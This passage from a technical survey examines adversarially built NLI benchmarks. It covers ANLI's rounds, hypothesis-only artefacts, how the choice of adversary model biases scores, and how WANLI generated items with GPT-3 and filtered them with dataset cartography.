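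All three models did worse in each successive round. RoBERTa's scores exaggerate the trend, because writers tried to fool BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3.

ALBERT, another encoder model from 2019, allows a better comparison of the rounds because annotators were never asked to fool it. In the dataset's documentation, Nie and colleagues report that it scored 73.6%, 58.6% and 53.4% on the test sets for rounds 1, 2 and 3. On the development sets it scored 76% in round 1 and 57% in both of the others. Its accuracy therefore fell most between rounds 1 and 2. Between rounds 2 and 3 it fell five points on the test sets and not at all on the development sets. With about a thousand items in each set, that is weak evidence that round 3 is harder than round 2.

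The adversary also changed most between the first two rounds. RoBERTa replaced BERT, and the training data grew to include FEVER and the first round of adversarial items. The third adversary was another RoBERTa model, trained with one more round of data.

### Writers who appear only in the test set

Earlier research on crowdsourced datasets had found that models can learn the habits of individual writers. To measure this, the team reserved some writers for the test set and kept all their items out of the training data. A model that has learned the other writers' habits should do worse on the reserved writers' items.

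Nie and colleagues call the difference between scores on the whole test set and on the reserved writers' items negligible, but this holds only for models with no ANLI training. Of those, BERT scored 19.8% on the whole set and 19.9% on the reserved writers' items, and RoBERTa scored 31.1% and 31.4%. After training on all three rounds, models scored about 3 to 5 points lower on the reserved writers' items. BERT scored 49.3% on the whole set and 44.2% on those items, XLNet 55.1% and 52.0%, and RoBERTa 53.7% and 49.7%.

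Gaps of three to five points matter when the whole score is about 20 points above chance. The reserved writers' items don't seem to be harder, since models without ANLI training did as well on them as on the whole test set. Training on ANLI probably taught the models something about how the regular workers write, or about the tricks they preferred. The whole test set includes the reserved writers' items, so the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must be somewhat larger.

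### What the hypothesis alone gives away

Nie and colleagues also trained hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa. The results depend heavily on the training data.

| RoBERTa's training data | What it reads | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Both texts | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | Both texts | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
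| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI does no better than chance on ANLI, so the loop succeeded in making those datasets' giveaway words useless. However, a hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI itself scored 43% to 50%. Nie and colleagues describe this as slightly above chance, which understates a score of 49.7% when chance is 33%.

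In rounds 2 and 3, reading the premise added less than three points. Nie and colleagues considered whether the test items are very difficult or the training data is poor. To rule out poor training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI's 163,000 training items alone. It scored about 86% on MultiNLI, as high as a BERT trained on 943,000 items from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the training data is good and the test is so difficult that even the best models of 2019 could do no better than a model that never saw the premise.

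Another reading is that ANLI has artefacts of its own, and that the full model got much of its score from them. Training on ANLI and FEVER raised the full model from 25.4% to 48.9% in round 2, but a model that ignored the premise scored almost as high. The MultiNLI result shows that ANLI's training data can teach a model to use premises, but the full model may still have got its points in rounds 2 and 3 without using them.

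*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022), a detailed study of the development items, contains some candidates for these artefacts. In SNLI, the longest hypotheses tend to be neutral, but in ANLI they tend to be contradictions, which average 11.4 words against 9.4 for neutral ones. An adversary trained on SNLI and MultiNLI would have learned the SNLI pattern, and writers may have succeeded more often when they broke it. Only about a fifth of the items that depend on numbers are neutral, so a date or an age in the hypothesis is probably also a clue that the label is not neutral. Numbers appear in 30% of the hypotheses in round 1 and 15% in round 3, which would fit the decline in hypothesis-only accuracy, though nobody has shown that the model used this clue.

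Both readings are probably partly true. The full model also has a handicap that the hypothesis-only model lacks, because writers in rounds 2 and 3 selected items that RoBERTa got wrong *with* the premise in view. Before any ANLI training, RoBERTa scored below chance on these items. The full model's near tie with the hypothesis-only model therefore doesn't prove that it ignored the premises. Comparing which items the two models got right would help settle whether it did, because heavy overlap would point to shared clues.

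Whichever reading is right, 33% is too low a bar for a model trained on ANLI. A score of 45% in round 2 or 3 is no evidence that such a model can draw inferences, because a similar model scored as high without seeing the premise.

### What the items require

For the original paper, a linguist sorted 500 development items from each round by the kind of inference they need. The paper's table and text give different figures for round 3. Numerical reasoning is needed in 10% of items according to the table and 17% according to the text, and inferences about word meaning in 27% and 31%.

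Williams and colleagues later extended the annotation to all 3,200 development items, using a hierarchy of 40 inference types. One expert spent several hundred hours annotating the items and marked a type only if a person would need that inference to reach the label. An item can have several types, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Type | What a reader has to do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
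|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Compare dates, count, work out an age | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Handle negation, synonyms, comparisons, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Work out whom a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Follow wordplay, reordered sentences, hints | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | Use outside facts or judge what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

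The development sets contain only the writers' successes, so this table is not a reliable ranking of model weaknesses. If 41% of the successes in round 1 involved numbers, BERT may have been bad with numbers, or the workers may have written about numbers most of the time. To tell which, we would need the same annotation for the failed attempts.

The fall in numerical items is easy to misread. Williams and colleagues expect a type of item to become rarer once the adversary has trained on it, and suggest this as a possible reason for the small drop in round 2. The much larger drop in round 3 is due to the source of the premises. Numerical reasoning appears in 39.7% of the items with Wikipedia premises but only 3.5% of those with fiction premises, because the opening lines of Wikipedia articles contain many dates. In round 3, only 200 of the 1,200 development items have Wikipedia premises. The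 published counts imply that about 40% of those 200 are numerical, much the same as in round 1, so writers given Wikipedia premises were still fooling the model with numbers.

Model performance on each type of item is a better measure of difficulty. Williams and colleagues fine-tuned five models on all the data and recorded the average probability each assigned to the correct label. ALBERT, the best of them, averaged 0.64 on numerical items, 0.63 on basic ones, 0.61 on reference and reasoning items, and 0.56 on tricky ones. These differences are small, which suggests that no single broad type accounts for ANLI's difficulty.

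Scores vary more across the narrower types. ALBERT averaged 0.70 on items about unlikely events and 0.67 on dates, but only 0.56 on items that need outside facts. It did worst, at 0.49, on items that depend on what a writer implies, and scored 0.51 on items where the reader must assume that a list is complete. In one such item, the premise is that linguistics analyses language form, meaning and context, and the hypothesis is that form and meaning are its only concerns.

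Some of these types are rare, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. But about a quarter of the items need outside facts, so rarity can't fully explain why those items are hard. Williams and colleagues also found that negation, sentence structure and working out what a pronoun refers to remained difficult despite being common.

For some items about implied meaning, it is unclear whether the model or the annotators made the error. In one, a premise from a short story says that Greg, answering a survey, "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis says that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". The model predicted entailment, which is correct by strict logic. The label is defensible under NLI's everyday standard, but the model's answer is a poor example of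 a reasoning failure.

### Does an item that needs outside facts still test entailment?

An average of 58% of items needed outside facts or reasoning in the original annotation, and 62% did in the fuller one. If most of a test depends on information that isn't in the premise, a low score might reflect missing knowledge more than poor inference.

The category is broader than its name suggests. Williams and colleagues marked 24% of all items as involving outside facts and another 9% as depending on one thing being part of another, such as Germany being in Europe. Most of the other items in the category involve judging whether something is likely, unlikely or a matter of opinion.

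About half of the reasoning items are neutral, and many of these test whether a model can answer without relying on background knowledge. In one premise, Sir Hugh Montgomery is the son of Adam Montgomery and his wife, and the hypothesis is that he had at least one sibling. He very probably did, but the premise doesn't establish this, so the correct label is neutral. The model answered "entailment". Such items are good tests of entailment because they separate what the text supports from what is only likely.

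Other items do require a background fact, and whether this is a problem depends on the fact. A news report in round 3 describes a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. Any reader would infer that, so the item is fair under the everyday definition. A hypothesis whose label depends on the fact that Rwanda has no coast is harder to defend, because a model that gets it wrong may be able to draw the inference and lack only the geographical fact.

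A few labels also become wrong over time. One premise says that *Toolbox Murders* is a 2004 horror film and a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis, "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", is labeled entailment, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is. A model that calculates the ages from today's date will be marked wrong. Only 5% of the development items involve reasoning about ages, and some of those can be solved from the premise alone, so the effect on the total score is small.

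A cautious user could leave out the items marked as needing outside facts and score the rest separately, but the marks are unreliable. When a second expert annotated 300 of the items, the two experts agreed 89% of the time on whether an item was numerical, but only 55% of the time on whether it needed outside facts, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. The first expert had marked 61 of the 300 as needing facts, and the second marked 174. The share of items that test knowledge as well as inference could therefore be a fifth or more than half, depending on which expert is right.

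## How the choice of adversary model shapes the score

Every test item in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) is one that a particular model, the adversary, got wrong. Another model's score therefore depends on how good that model is and on how closely its errors resemble the adversary's.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and model A gets 900 right. The builders keep only the 100 that A got wrong. Model B also gets 900 of the original items right and misses 50 of the 100 kept items. Model C gets only 800 of the original items right, but misses just 30 of the kept items.

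| Model | All 1,000 items | The 100 kept | The 900 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 94.4% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 81.1% |

C beats B by 20 points on the new test, although it is 10 points worse on the full one. C also made 170 errors that A didn't make, but the builders discarded all of those items. For any model M,

score of M = 1 − (errors M shares with A ÷ errors A made)

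If the models' errors were unrelated, B would get about 10 of the 100 kept items wrong and C about 20, and the new test would rank them correctly. Real models' errors overlap more. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because some items are hard for any model. But two models may share errors because they learned from similar text in a similar way, and the score doesn't separate these causes.

### The adversaries' own scores in ANLI

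The table gives some of Nie and colleagues' results on ANLI's test sets, with each adversary's score on its own round in bold. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Labelled training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | **0.0%** | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI, rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
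| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | **19.3%** | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | **20.4%** |

The top two rows make the fairest comparison because both models were trained on the same labelled data. RoBERTa beat BERT by 1 point on SNLI and 4 points on MultiNLI. It was 48 points ahead on round 1, where writers tried to fool BERT, but 4 and 7 points behind on rounds 2 and 3, where they tried to fool RoBERTa.

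The RoBERTa model in the second row also scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3, although it was not one of the adversaries, which had trained on more data. The penalty therefore seems to extend to other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

On round 3, the RoBERTa adversary scored 20.4%, while the BERT trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4%. The same RoBERTa had outscored that BERT on SNLI, MultiNLI and round 1. Nie and colleagues infer from such reversals that the models have different weaknesses. But 33.4% is about what guessing would score, so BERT's lead on round 3 doesn't show that it could solve these items. The round 3 scores clearly show only that RoBERTa made systematic errors that BERT didn't fully share.

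BERT scored zero because it was the only adversary in round 1. Rounds 2 and 3 rotated among several RoBERTa models, so a single model could get some of the kept items right, though it still got about 80% wrong. Nie and colleagues reasonably conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general.

### Eighteen adversaries compared

ANLI has only two kinds of adversary, which is too few to establish a pattern. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 pretrained models, from a small RoBERTa variant that scored 60.2% on MultiNLI to a large DeBERTa that scored 90.8%. The study used each model in turn as the adversary and evaluated all 18 on each resulting test set.

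Phang and colleagues filtered existing validation sets instead of having people write new items. They applied an adapted version of the AFLite algorithm to SNLI, MultiNLI and the multiple-choice datasets Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. For the two NLI datasets, they first fine-tuned the adversary on a tenth of the training data and used it to convert each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of the converted training items. If enough classifiers labelled a validation item correctly, AFLite removed it as easy, and the process repeated until few items were left to remove.

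Filtering with a stronger adversary produced a harder test. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues ignored results on tests that a model's own pretrained network had filtered.

In those cases, the model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Phang and colleagues trained the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering, so the two shared only their pretraining and some labelled data. This supports the reading of ANLI above. In a smaller check on ANLI, they fine-tuned their own RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, and it too scored markedly below chance on rounds 2 and 3.

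The unstable rankings are less conclusive than the adversary's drop in score. As Phang and colleagues point out, if a filter removes nearly every example the models can solve, they will all score close to chance and much of their order will be random. On the filtered NLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%. Many were also close together before filtering. Seven scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI set, so a model could fall several places by losing less than two points.

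Filtering with stronger adversaries left SNLI and MultiNLI items on which the crowd workers had agreed less. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. This kind of filter will concentrate wrong labels in any case, because it keeps mislabelled items that the adversary answers correctly. If 20 of the 1,000 items in the worked example were mislabelled and A answered them all correctly, they would make up 2% of the original test and 20% of the filtered one.

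### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial test sets on principle. They argue that if one model clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. An adversarial test doesn't provide this evidence, because a model can do well by making fewer errors than the adversary or just by making different ones, as C did. Researchers could even exploit this by pretraining a new model only on text that the adversary never saw.

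They also argue that selection can remove parts of the task. If the adversary handles negation well, for example, few items that depend on negation will remain in the test set, so a later model that is bad at negation would lose almost no points.

The evidence on lost coverage is mixed. Williams and colleagues annotated ANLI and found each of five broad types of inference in at least a fifth of the development items in every round, so no broad type disappeared. But the easy forms of each type could still be missing, and a new model may fail on those.

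*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports 20 rounds of data collection on ten passages, with and without a model for the writers to fool. Writers who faced a regularly updated model produced more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than those who faced none. This counts against the objection that adversarial writing makes data narrower. However, that objection is about test sets that leave out items that failed to fool the model, and these were training sets that included them.

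A hard test is also not necessarily good at telling models apart. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, estimated the two properties separately for 29 datasets, using a statistical method from educational testing. It models the chance that a model of ability θ answers an item correctly as

p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here β is the item's difficulty, γ is the chance of guessing it, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. ANLI had many difficult items, but Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO were best at separating the strongest models of the time. HellaSwag's builders had used adversarial filtering, so the technique doesn't always make a test useless for comparing models. The formula assumes that more able models always do better on an item, so it can't represent an item that somebody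 selected because a strong model failed it.

### Four replies

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe an online platform for adversarial data collection and recommend having writers face many different model architectures at once. A fourth round of NLI collection on the platform used two. They doubted that dependence on the adversary was a big problem yet, because ANLI's results didn't differ dramatically between models. Models trained on all three rounds did score within five points of each other on rounds 2 and 3, but the scores in the table above differ dramatically.

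ANLI's results suggest that the adversaries need different pretraining, since RoBERTa scored below chance even when the adversaries were several RoBERTas with different seeds. But a varied group still only spreads the penalty among its members. In the worked example, if the builders kept the 50 items that both A and B got wrong, A and B would both score zero and C could still score above them. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. Phang and colleagues expect a mixed group to reduce the penalty on any one model, but not the bias towards items with disputed labels.

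Collecting a new round of examples makes the benchmark hard again, but the adversary is usually the best model available, so the new test penalises that model. Kiela and colleagues advise testing on all rounds together with good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Combining rounds dilutes the penalty when they have different adversaries. In ANLI, RoBERTa was the adversary for the last two of the three rounds, so giving recent rounds more weight would penalise it more.

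Verifying labels, as in ANLI, deals well with wrong labels but not with errors that the evaluated models share with the adversary, since the adversary still failed the correctly labelled items. A simple majority may not be enough either. The SNLI and MultiNLI items that Phang and colleagues filtered all had majority labels, and the filter still favoured those that annotators disagreed on. Wallace and colleagues were stricter, keeping an item only if its first three checkers all agreed or, failing that, four out of five did.

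**The effect fades for models unlike the adversary.** This is the best supported of the four, though the early evidence for it is weak. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the smaller versions scored almost exactly 33% on ANLI, whereas RoBERTa had scored well below that. The penalty may not have applied to them, or they may have been guessing. On round 2, where the RoBERTa adversary scored 19.3%, the full GPT-3 scored 34% to 35%, and a larger model, MT-NLG, scored 37% to 40%, according to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

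Later models give better evidence because they score well above chance. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, now more than two years old, on the round 3 development items. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, although none exceeded 70%. The three Llama models also ranked in order of size, as one would expect if the test measured ability rather than resemblance to RoBERTa. The identity of ANLI's adversaries is probably a minor concern when comparing current language models, but it remains a serious one when comparing encoder models.

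### Checks for a user

Anyone reporting a score on an adversarial test should name the adversary, including its pretrained network and the labelled data it was trained on. For ANLI, they need to do this for each round, because a combined score mixes one round aimed at BERT with two aimed at RoBERTa.

The ranking should then exclude models related to the adversary. Williams and colleagues excluded them when comparing models on round 3, and found no clear winner among the rest. Model names are only a rough guide to which models are related. In Williams and colleagues' data, the predictions of the two RoBERTa adversaries had a correlation of 0.70, but so did those of BERT and ALBERT, which were pretrained separately. It is safer to measure how often two models make the same errors on ordinary items.

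With enough models, a user can also test for a family effect directly. *OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine written by several language models, compares each model's accuracy on questions from its own family with its accuracy on the others. Google's questions were harder for every model, which suggests real difficulty, while Anthropic's were easier only for Anthropic's models, which suggests a family effect. The comparison needs enough models from outside the families used to build the test. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer, then compared 15 models from those families with three others. Two families scored higher than the three other models. The paper attributes this to the families' safety training, but three models are too few to rule out an effect of the filter.

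The most useful addition is a score on an unselected sample, meaning items from the same writers and sources that nobody filtered by a model's answers. In the worked example, B would again score above C on a random sample of the original 1,000 items. ANLI has no such test set. Its training set is a near substitute because it includes the items that failed to fool the model, but someone would have to check their labels first, and the sample would be no use for testing a model trained on them.

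Another option is to write new items without a model. Wallace and colleagues did this for their ten passages, with eight researchers writing 1,000 items in total. They collected 15 labels for each item and removed the 21 items on which nine or fewer workers chose the intended answer. Other workers then answered 93.2% correctly. For skills other than NLI, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plots each model's accuracy on an adversarial test against its accuracy on an ordinary test of the same skill, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. A similar plot for NLI would show the adversary far below the line and models of similar ordinary accuracy closer to it.

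## Generating items that repeat a hard reasoning pattern: WANLI

In ANLI's later rounds, people spent about five minutes writing for each verified model error. It takes less human effort to start from items already known to be hard and generate new ones that need the same kind of reasoning. For WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI), Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the new items and people check them. The dataset has 107,885 items, of which 5,000 form the test set.

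### One pattern, two items

In one MultiNLI item, the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" entails the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect". Given this item and four similar ones, GPT-3 generated another entailment, with the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

Both items rely on the same inference, that if something holds in a certain percentage of cases, its opposite holds in the rest. The reader has to subtract from 100 and recognise that the two conditions cover every case. The topic, the numbers and most of the wording are different. The old item is about the probability that a part is sound, and the new one is about a share of seats. The old item uses the word "defect" in both texts, while the new one requires the reader to know that "vacant" and "occupied"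 are opposites. The new item is therefore a related problem rather than a paraphrase, and it could be easier or harder than the original.

The other examples in the prompt show a broader pattern of reasoning from part of a whole to the rest. In one, the fact that a destination is less crowded in the other three seasons implies that it is busiest in summer. In another, a statement about six US states implies something about the remaining 44. GPT-3 could have applied this pattern to any whole, but it wrote about percentages, which also appear in three of the five examples it was given.

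Other patterns don't involve numbers. From "She ducked and parried the blow", a reader infers that she ducked in order to miss the blow. In GPT-3's version, a driver stepped on the brake and the car stopped, and the hypothesis is that she braked to stop the car.

### Finding the seeds

Liu and colleagues chose their starting items, or seeds, with dataset cartography, a method from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. It tracks how a model's prediction for each training item changes during training. After every epoch, meaning one full pass through the training data, it records the probability that the model gives to the item's correct label. Two statistics summarise these probabilities:

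confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ* | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[ (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ* | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ]

Here xᵢ is the premise and hypothesis pair, yᵢ* is its correct label, E is the number of epochs and pₑ is the model's probability after epoch e. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation.

Most SNLI items are "easy to learn", with high confidence and low variability. Items with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn", because the model keeps getting them wrong. Items with high variability are "ambiguous", a term that here describes only the model's inconsistency. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared these statistics with the votes of SNLI's annotators and found that low confidence often went with human disagreement. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about whether people disagreed.

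Many of the hard-to-learn items have wrong labels, which makes them less suitable as seeds. A simple classifier that used only confidence flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 training items as probable errors. Two of the researchers relabelled a small sample and judged 76% of its flagged items to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. Some evidence also suggested that ambiguous items are useful for training. A RoBERTa model trained on the most ambiguous third of SNLI scored 63.5% on a separate diagnostic test, against 61.8% for one trained on everything. The gain is small for a test of about 1,100 items, especially as both figures are the best of three runs.

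For WANLI, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI for five epochs and took the most ambiguous 25% of items with each label, which gave them 98,176 seeds. They left out the telephone transcripts because the text was often garbled and the correct label unclear.

WANLI then matched each seed with four neighbours, the most similar items with the same label. Similarity is measured by comparing the long lists of numbers that RoBERTa computes from each pair before choosing a label. The model learned to compute these numbers in a way that helps it pick labels, so neighbours should have similar reasoning even when their topics differ. The published examples fit this description, but the evidence comes from reading examples, not from counting how often neighbours share a pattern.

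### Writing and filtering

Each prompt contained the four neighbours, then the seed, and an instruction to write another pair of sentences with the same relationship. The label appeared between premise and hypothesis as "Implication", "Possibility" or "Contradiction". Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, generated five new items per prompt by continuing the pattern, without having to solve an NLI item.

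| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Seeds, each with its own prompt | 98,176 |
| New pairs in a usable format | 372,404 |
| Left after removing obvious failures | 287,241 |
| Left after the variability filter | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by two people | 118,724 |
| In the finished dataset | 107,885 |

Most of the obvious failures, 79,278 of them, had a hypothesis identical to the premise. Another 4,732 copied an example from the prompt.

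The next step was to keep the items that RoBERTa found ambiguous. Ordinary variability requires a correct label and a model that trained on the item, and the new items had neither. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the saved versions of RoBERTa from each epoch on every new item and calculated its *estimated max variability*:

σᵢ = max over y ∈ Y of SD{ pₑ(y | xᵢ) : e = 1, …, E }

Y is the set of three labels, and SD is the standard deviation across the E saved versions, or checkpoints. The formula computes a standard deviation for each label and keeps the largest. Suppose that four checkpoints give these probabilities for one new item:

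| Checkpoint | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

For entailment, the differences from the mean are −0.30, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.10. Their squares average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.22. This is the largest of the three standard deviations, so the item's estimated max variability is 0.22. If reviewers later label the item a contradiction, the standard deviation for the correct label is only 0.05, so the estimate can be far too high.

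An item gets a value near zero if every checkpoint confidently picks the same label, whether or not that label is right. The filter therefore tends to remove items that RoBERTa consistently gets wrong, the kind ANLI's writers earned bonuses for. But because it doesn't use labels, it doesn't favour mislabelled items the way a filter based on model errors does.

To check the estimate, Liu and colleagues held out 3,928 MultiNLI items and compared each item's estimated value with its ordinary variability in a model trained on those items. The correlation was 0.53, which they call high, but the estimate accounts for only a little over a quarter of the variation. The half of the items they kept is probably more ambiguous on average than the half they dropped, though many individual items are probably in the wrong half.

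### Human review

Two Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each remaining item. Each worker could label it, revise it and then label it, or discard it. Liu and colleagues dropped an item if either worker discarded it, and kept a revision only if both workers had revised the item. In pilot studies, workers who revised freely had often reintroduced familiar artefacts. Only 3.54% of the final items contain revisions, most of them small. In one, "Violence will decline" became "Violence has declined" to match the premise's tense.

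On items that both workers labelled without revising, their agreement had a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues kept one at random.

Generating WANLI's items by machine made them cheap to write, but people still had to be paid to check them. The GPT-3 fees were $678. Reviewing each of the 118,724 items twice cost about $28,500, at 12 cents per review.

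The reviewers followed detailed conventions. One was that a statement entails a question it answers, so "Jane is coming at 6" entails "When is Jane coming?" Another was that someone who says they were obsessed with the supernatural when they were young is no longer obsessed. These choices are reasonable, but MultiNLI's workers may not have made the same ones, so a model trained on MultiNLI could lose some points on WANLI for following a different labelling rule.

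### Too few contradictions

Liu and colleagues kept equal numbers of items intended for each label, but only 15% of the finished dataset is labelled contradiction. If the reviewed items were still balanced, well over half of the intended contradictions must have received another label or been dropped. This is probably because GPT-3 learned from mostly coherent text, in which a sentence rarely contradicts the one before it.

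The test set has 2,397 neutral items, 1,858 entailments and 745 contradictions, so a program that always answers "neutral" scores 47.9%. In *WANLI*, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored 64.6%, which is 17 points above that program. On a balanced test, the same score would be 31 points above it. Contradictions also have little effect on the total, since a model that missed half of them would lose only 7.5 points.

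### Which patterns carry over

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 copied simple transformations more reliably than abstract reasoning. A swap of "north" for "south" is visible in the wording, but the wording of a neutral item doesn't show that the reasoning depends on, say, a plan possibly failing to achieve its goal. Failed copies could still become useful items, because reviewers labelled each item by its text, regardless of the label intended in the prompt. But the more abstract patterns are probably rarer in WANLI than among its seeds. Current models would probably copy such patterns better than Curie, the very old GPT-3 model used for WANLI.

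A pattern that is rare in MultiNLI also provides few seeds for WANLI. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, trained a classifier to separate entailments that a text states from those that it only implies, as when "I am too tired" implies a refusal. Annotators agreed with 92% of its decisions. It classed 5.5% of WANLI's entailments as implied, which is much closer to MultiNLI's 3.7% than to ANLI's 15.7%.

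WANLI's difficulty is also relative to one model, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which was used to select the seeds, find their neighbours and filter the generated items. Swayamdipta and colleagues note that the region of the data map an item falls into can change with the model architecture, so another model might have produced quite a different dataset.

Selecting items with a RoBERTa model seems to matter less for scores in WANLI than adversarial selection did in ANLI. Because the WANLI filter selected items on which the model's predictions varied, a RoBERTa like the one used for selection still scored 64.6%, while ANLI's adversaries scored well below chance on their own rounds. T5-base, which was not used to build WANLI, scored 61.7% after the same training on MultiNLI. T5-base is a smaller model, so this doesn't rule out a penalty for RoBERTa, but any penalty must be modest. It is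 harder to say which stage made the items difficult, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to build versions of the dataset without the neighbours or the filter.

### Fewer old artefacts, some new ones

To look for artefacts, Liu and colleagues balanced WANLI's labels and trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. It scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size. Both scores are above chance, so the hypotheses in both datasets help predict the label, though less so in WANLI.

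In WANLI, the premise alone can also help a model predict the label. This cannot happen in MultiNLI, which pairs each premise with one hypothesis for every label. GPT-3 wrote new premises as well as hypotheses for WANLI, and a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than one that saw only the hypotheses. Tests of generated items should therefore also include a premise-only model.

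The words that give away the label also changed. "No" and "not" still predict a label, but so do "second" and "was", for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suspect this comes from the prompts, which used a different marker word and different examples for each label. WANLI is better than MultiNLI in another respect, because how similar the premise and hypothesis are in meaning hardly helps to tell neutral items from contradictions.

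Generated text can be narrow in ways that don't affect the labels. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

The random split into training and test sets creates another problem for models trained on WANLI, because a training item and a test item can come from the same prompt. The final items come from 57,825 seeds, an average of nearly two items per seed.

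### What happens without varied prompts or filtering

The problem can be much worse, as in the model-written versions of SNLI where Proebsting and Poliak found hypothesis-only scores of 86% to 96%. They studied raw output from a single prompt, with no filter or human revision. These scores aren't directly comparable with WANLI's 41.6%, because Proebsting and Poliak's BERT classifier is stronger than fastText and SNLI's premises are simpler than MultiNLI's. But the gap is very large, and one plausible reason is that almost every set of five WANLI items came from a different prompt.

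In the 2025 study, Llama 2 used "Someone" as a subject in neutral hypotheses about 4,100 times, and the word appeared in the prompt's one neutral example. A few such habits were enough to identify many of the labels. With only ten words as input, a simple classifier got more than 60% right on each model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most frequent label.

The language models also wrote hypotheses with some of the same patterns as the crowd workers'. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the original SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test items and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 evidently used many of the same patterns, such as general words for entailments, and used them more consistently. A test set written this way would not be a good OOD test for a model trained on SNLI, because the shortcuts learned from SNLI would work even better on it.

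Proebsting and Poliak also found social stereotypes in GPT-4's hypotheses. "Woman" was unusually likely to appear with "oven" and "baking", and "men" with "suits" and "football". SNLI's human writers had produced similar associations.

### Later generated test sets

In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) reused WANLI's method to generate sentences that people can read in more than one way. They took WANLI items on which the two reviewers had disagreed and used them as seeds for InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3, to write new items. Linguistics students then gave each item every label that some reading would justify. The resulting set, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 items, including 142 that the researchers chose or wrote by hand. Only 35% have more than one label, so often either the seed's ambiguity did not carry over to the new item, or the seed was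 never ambiguous and a reviewer had made a mistake.

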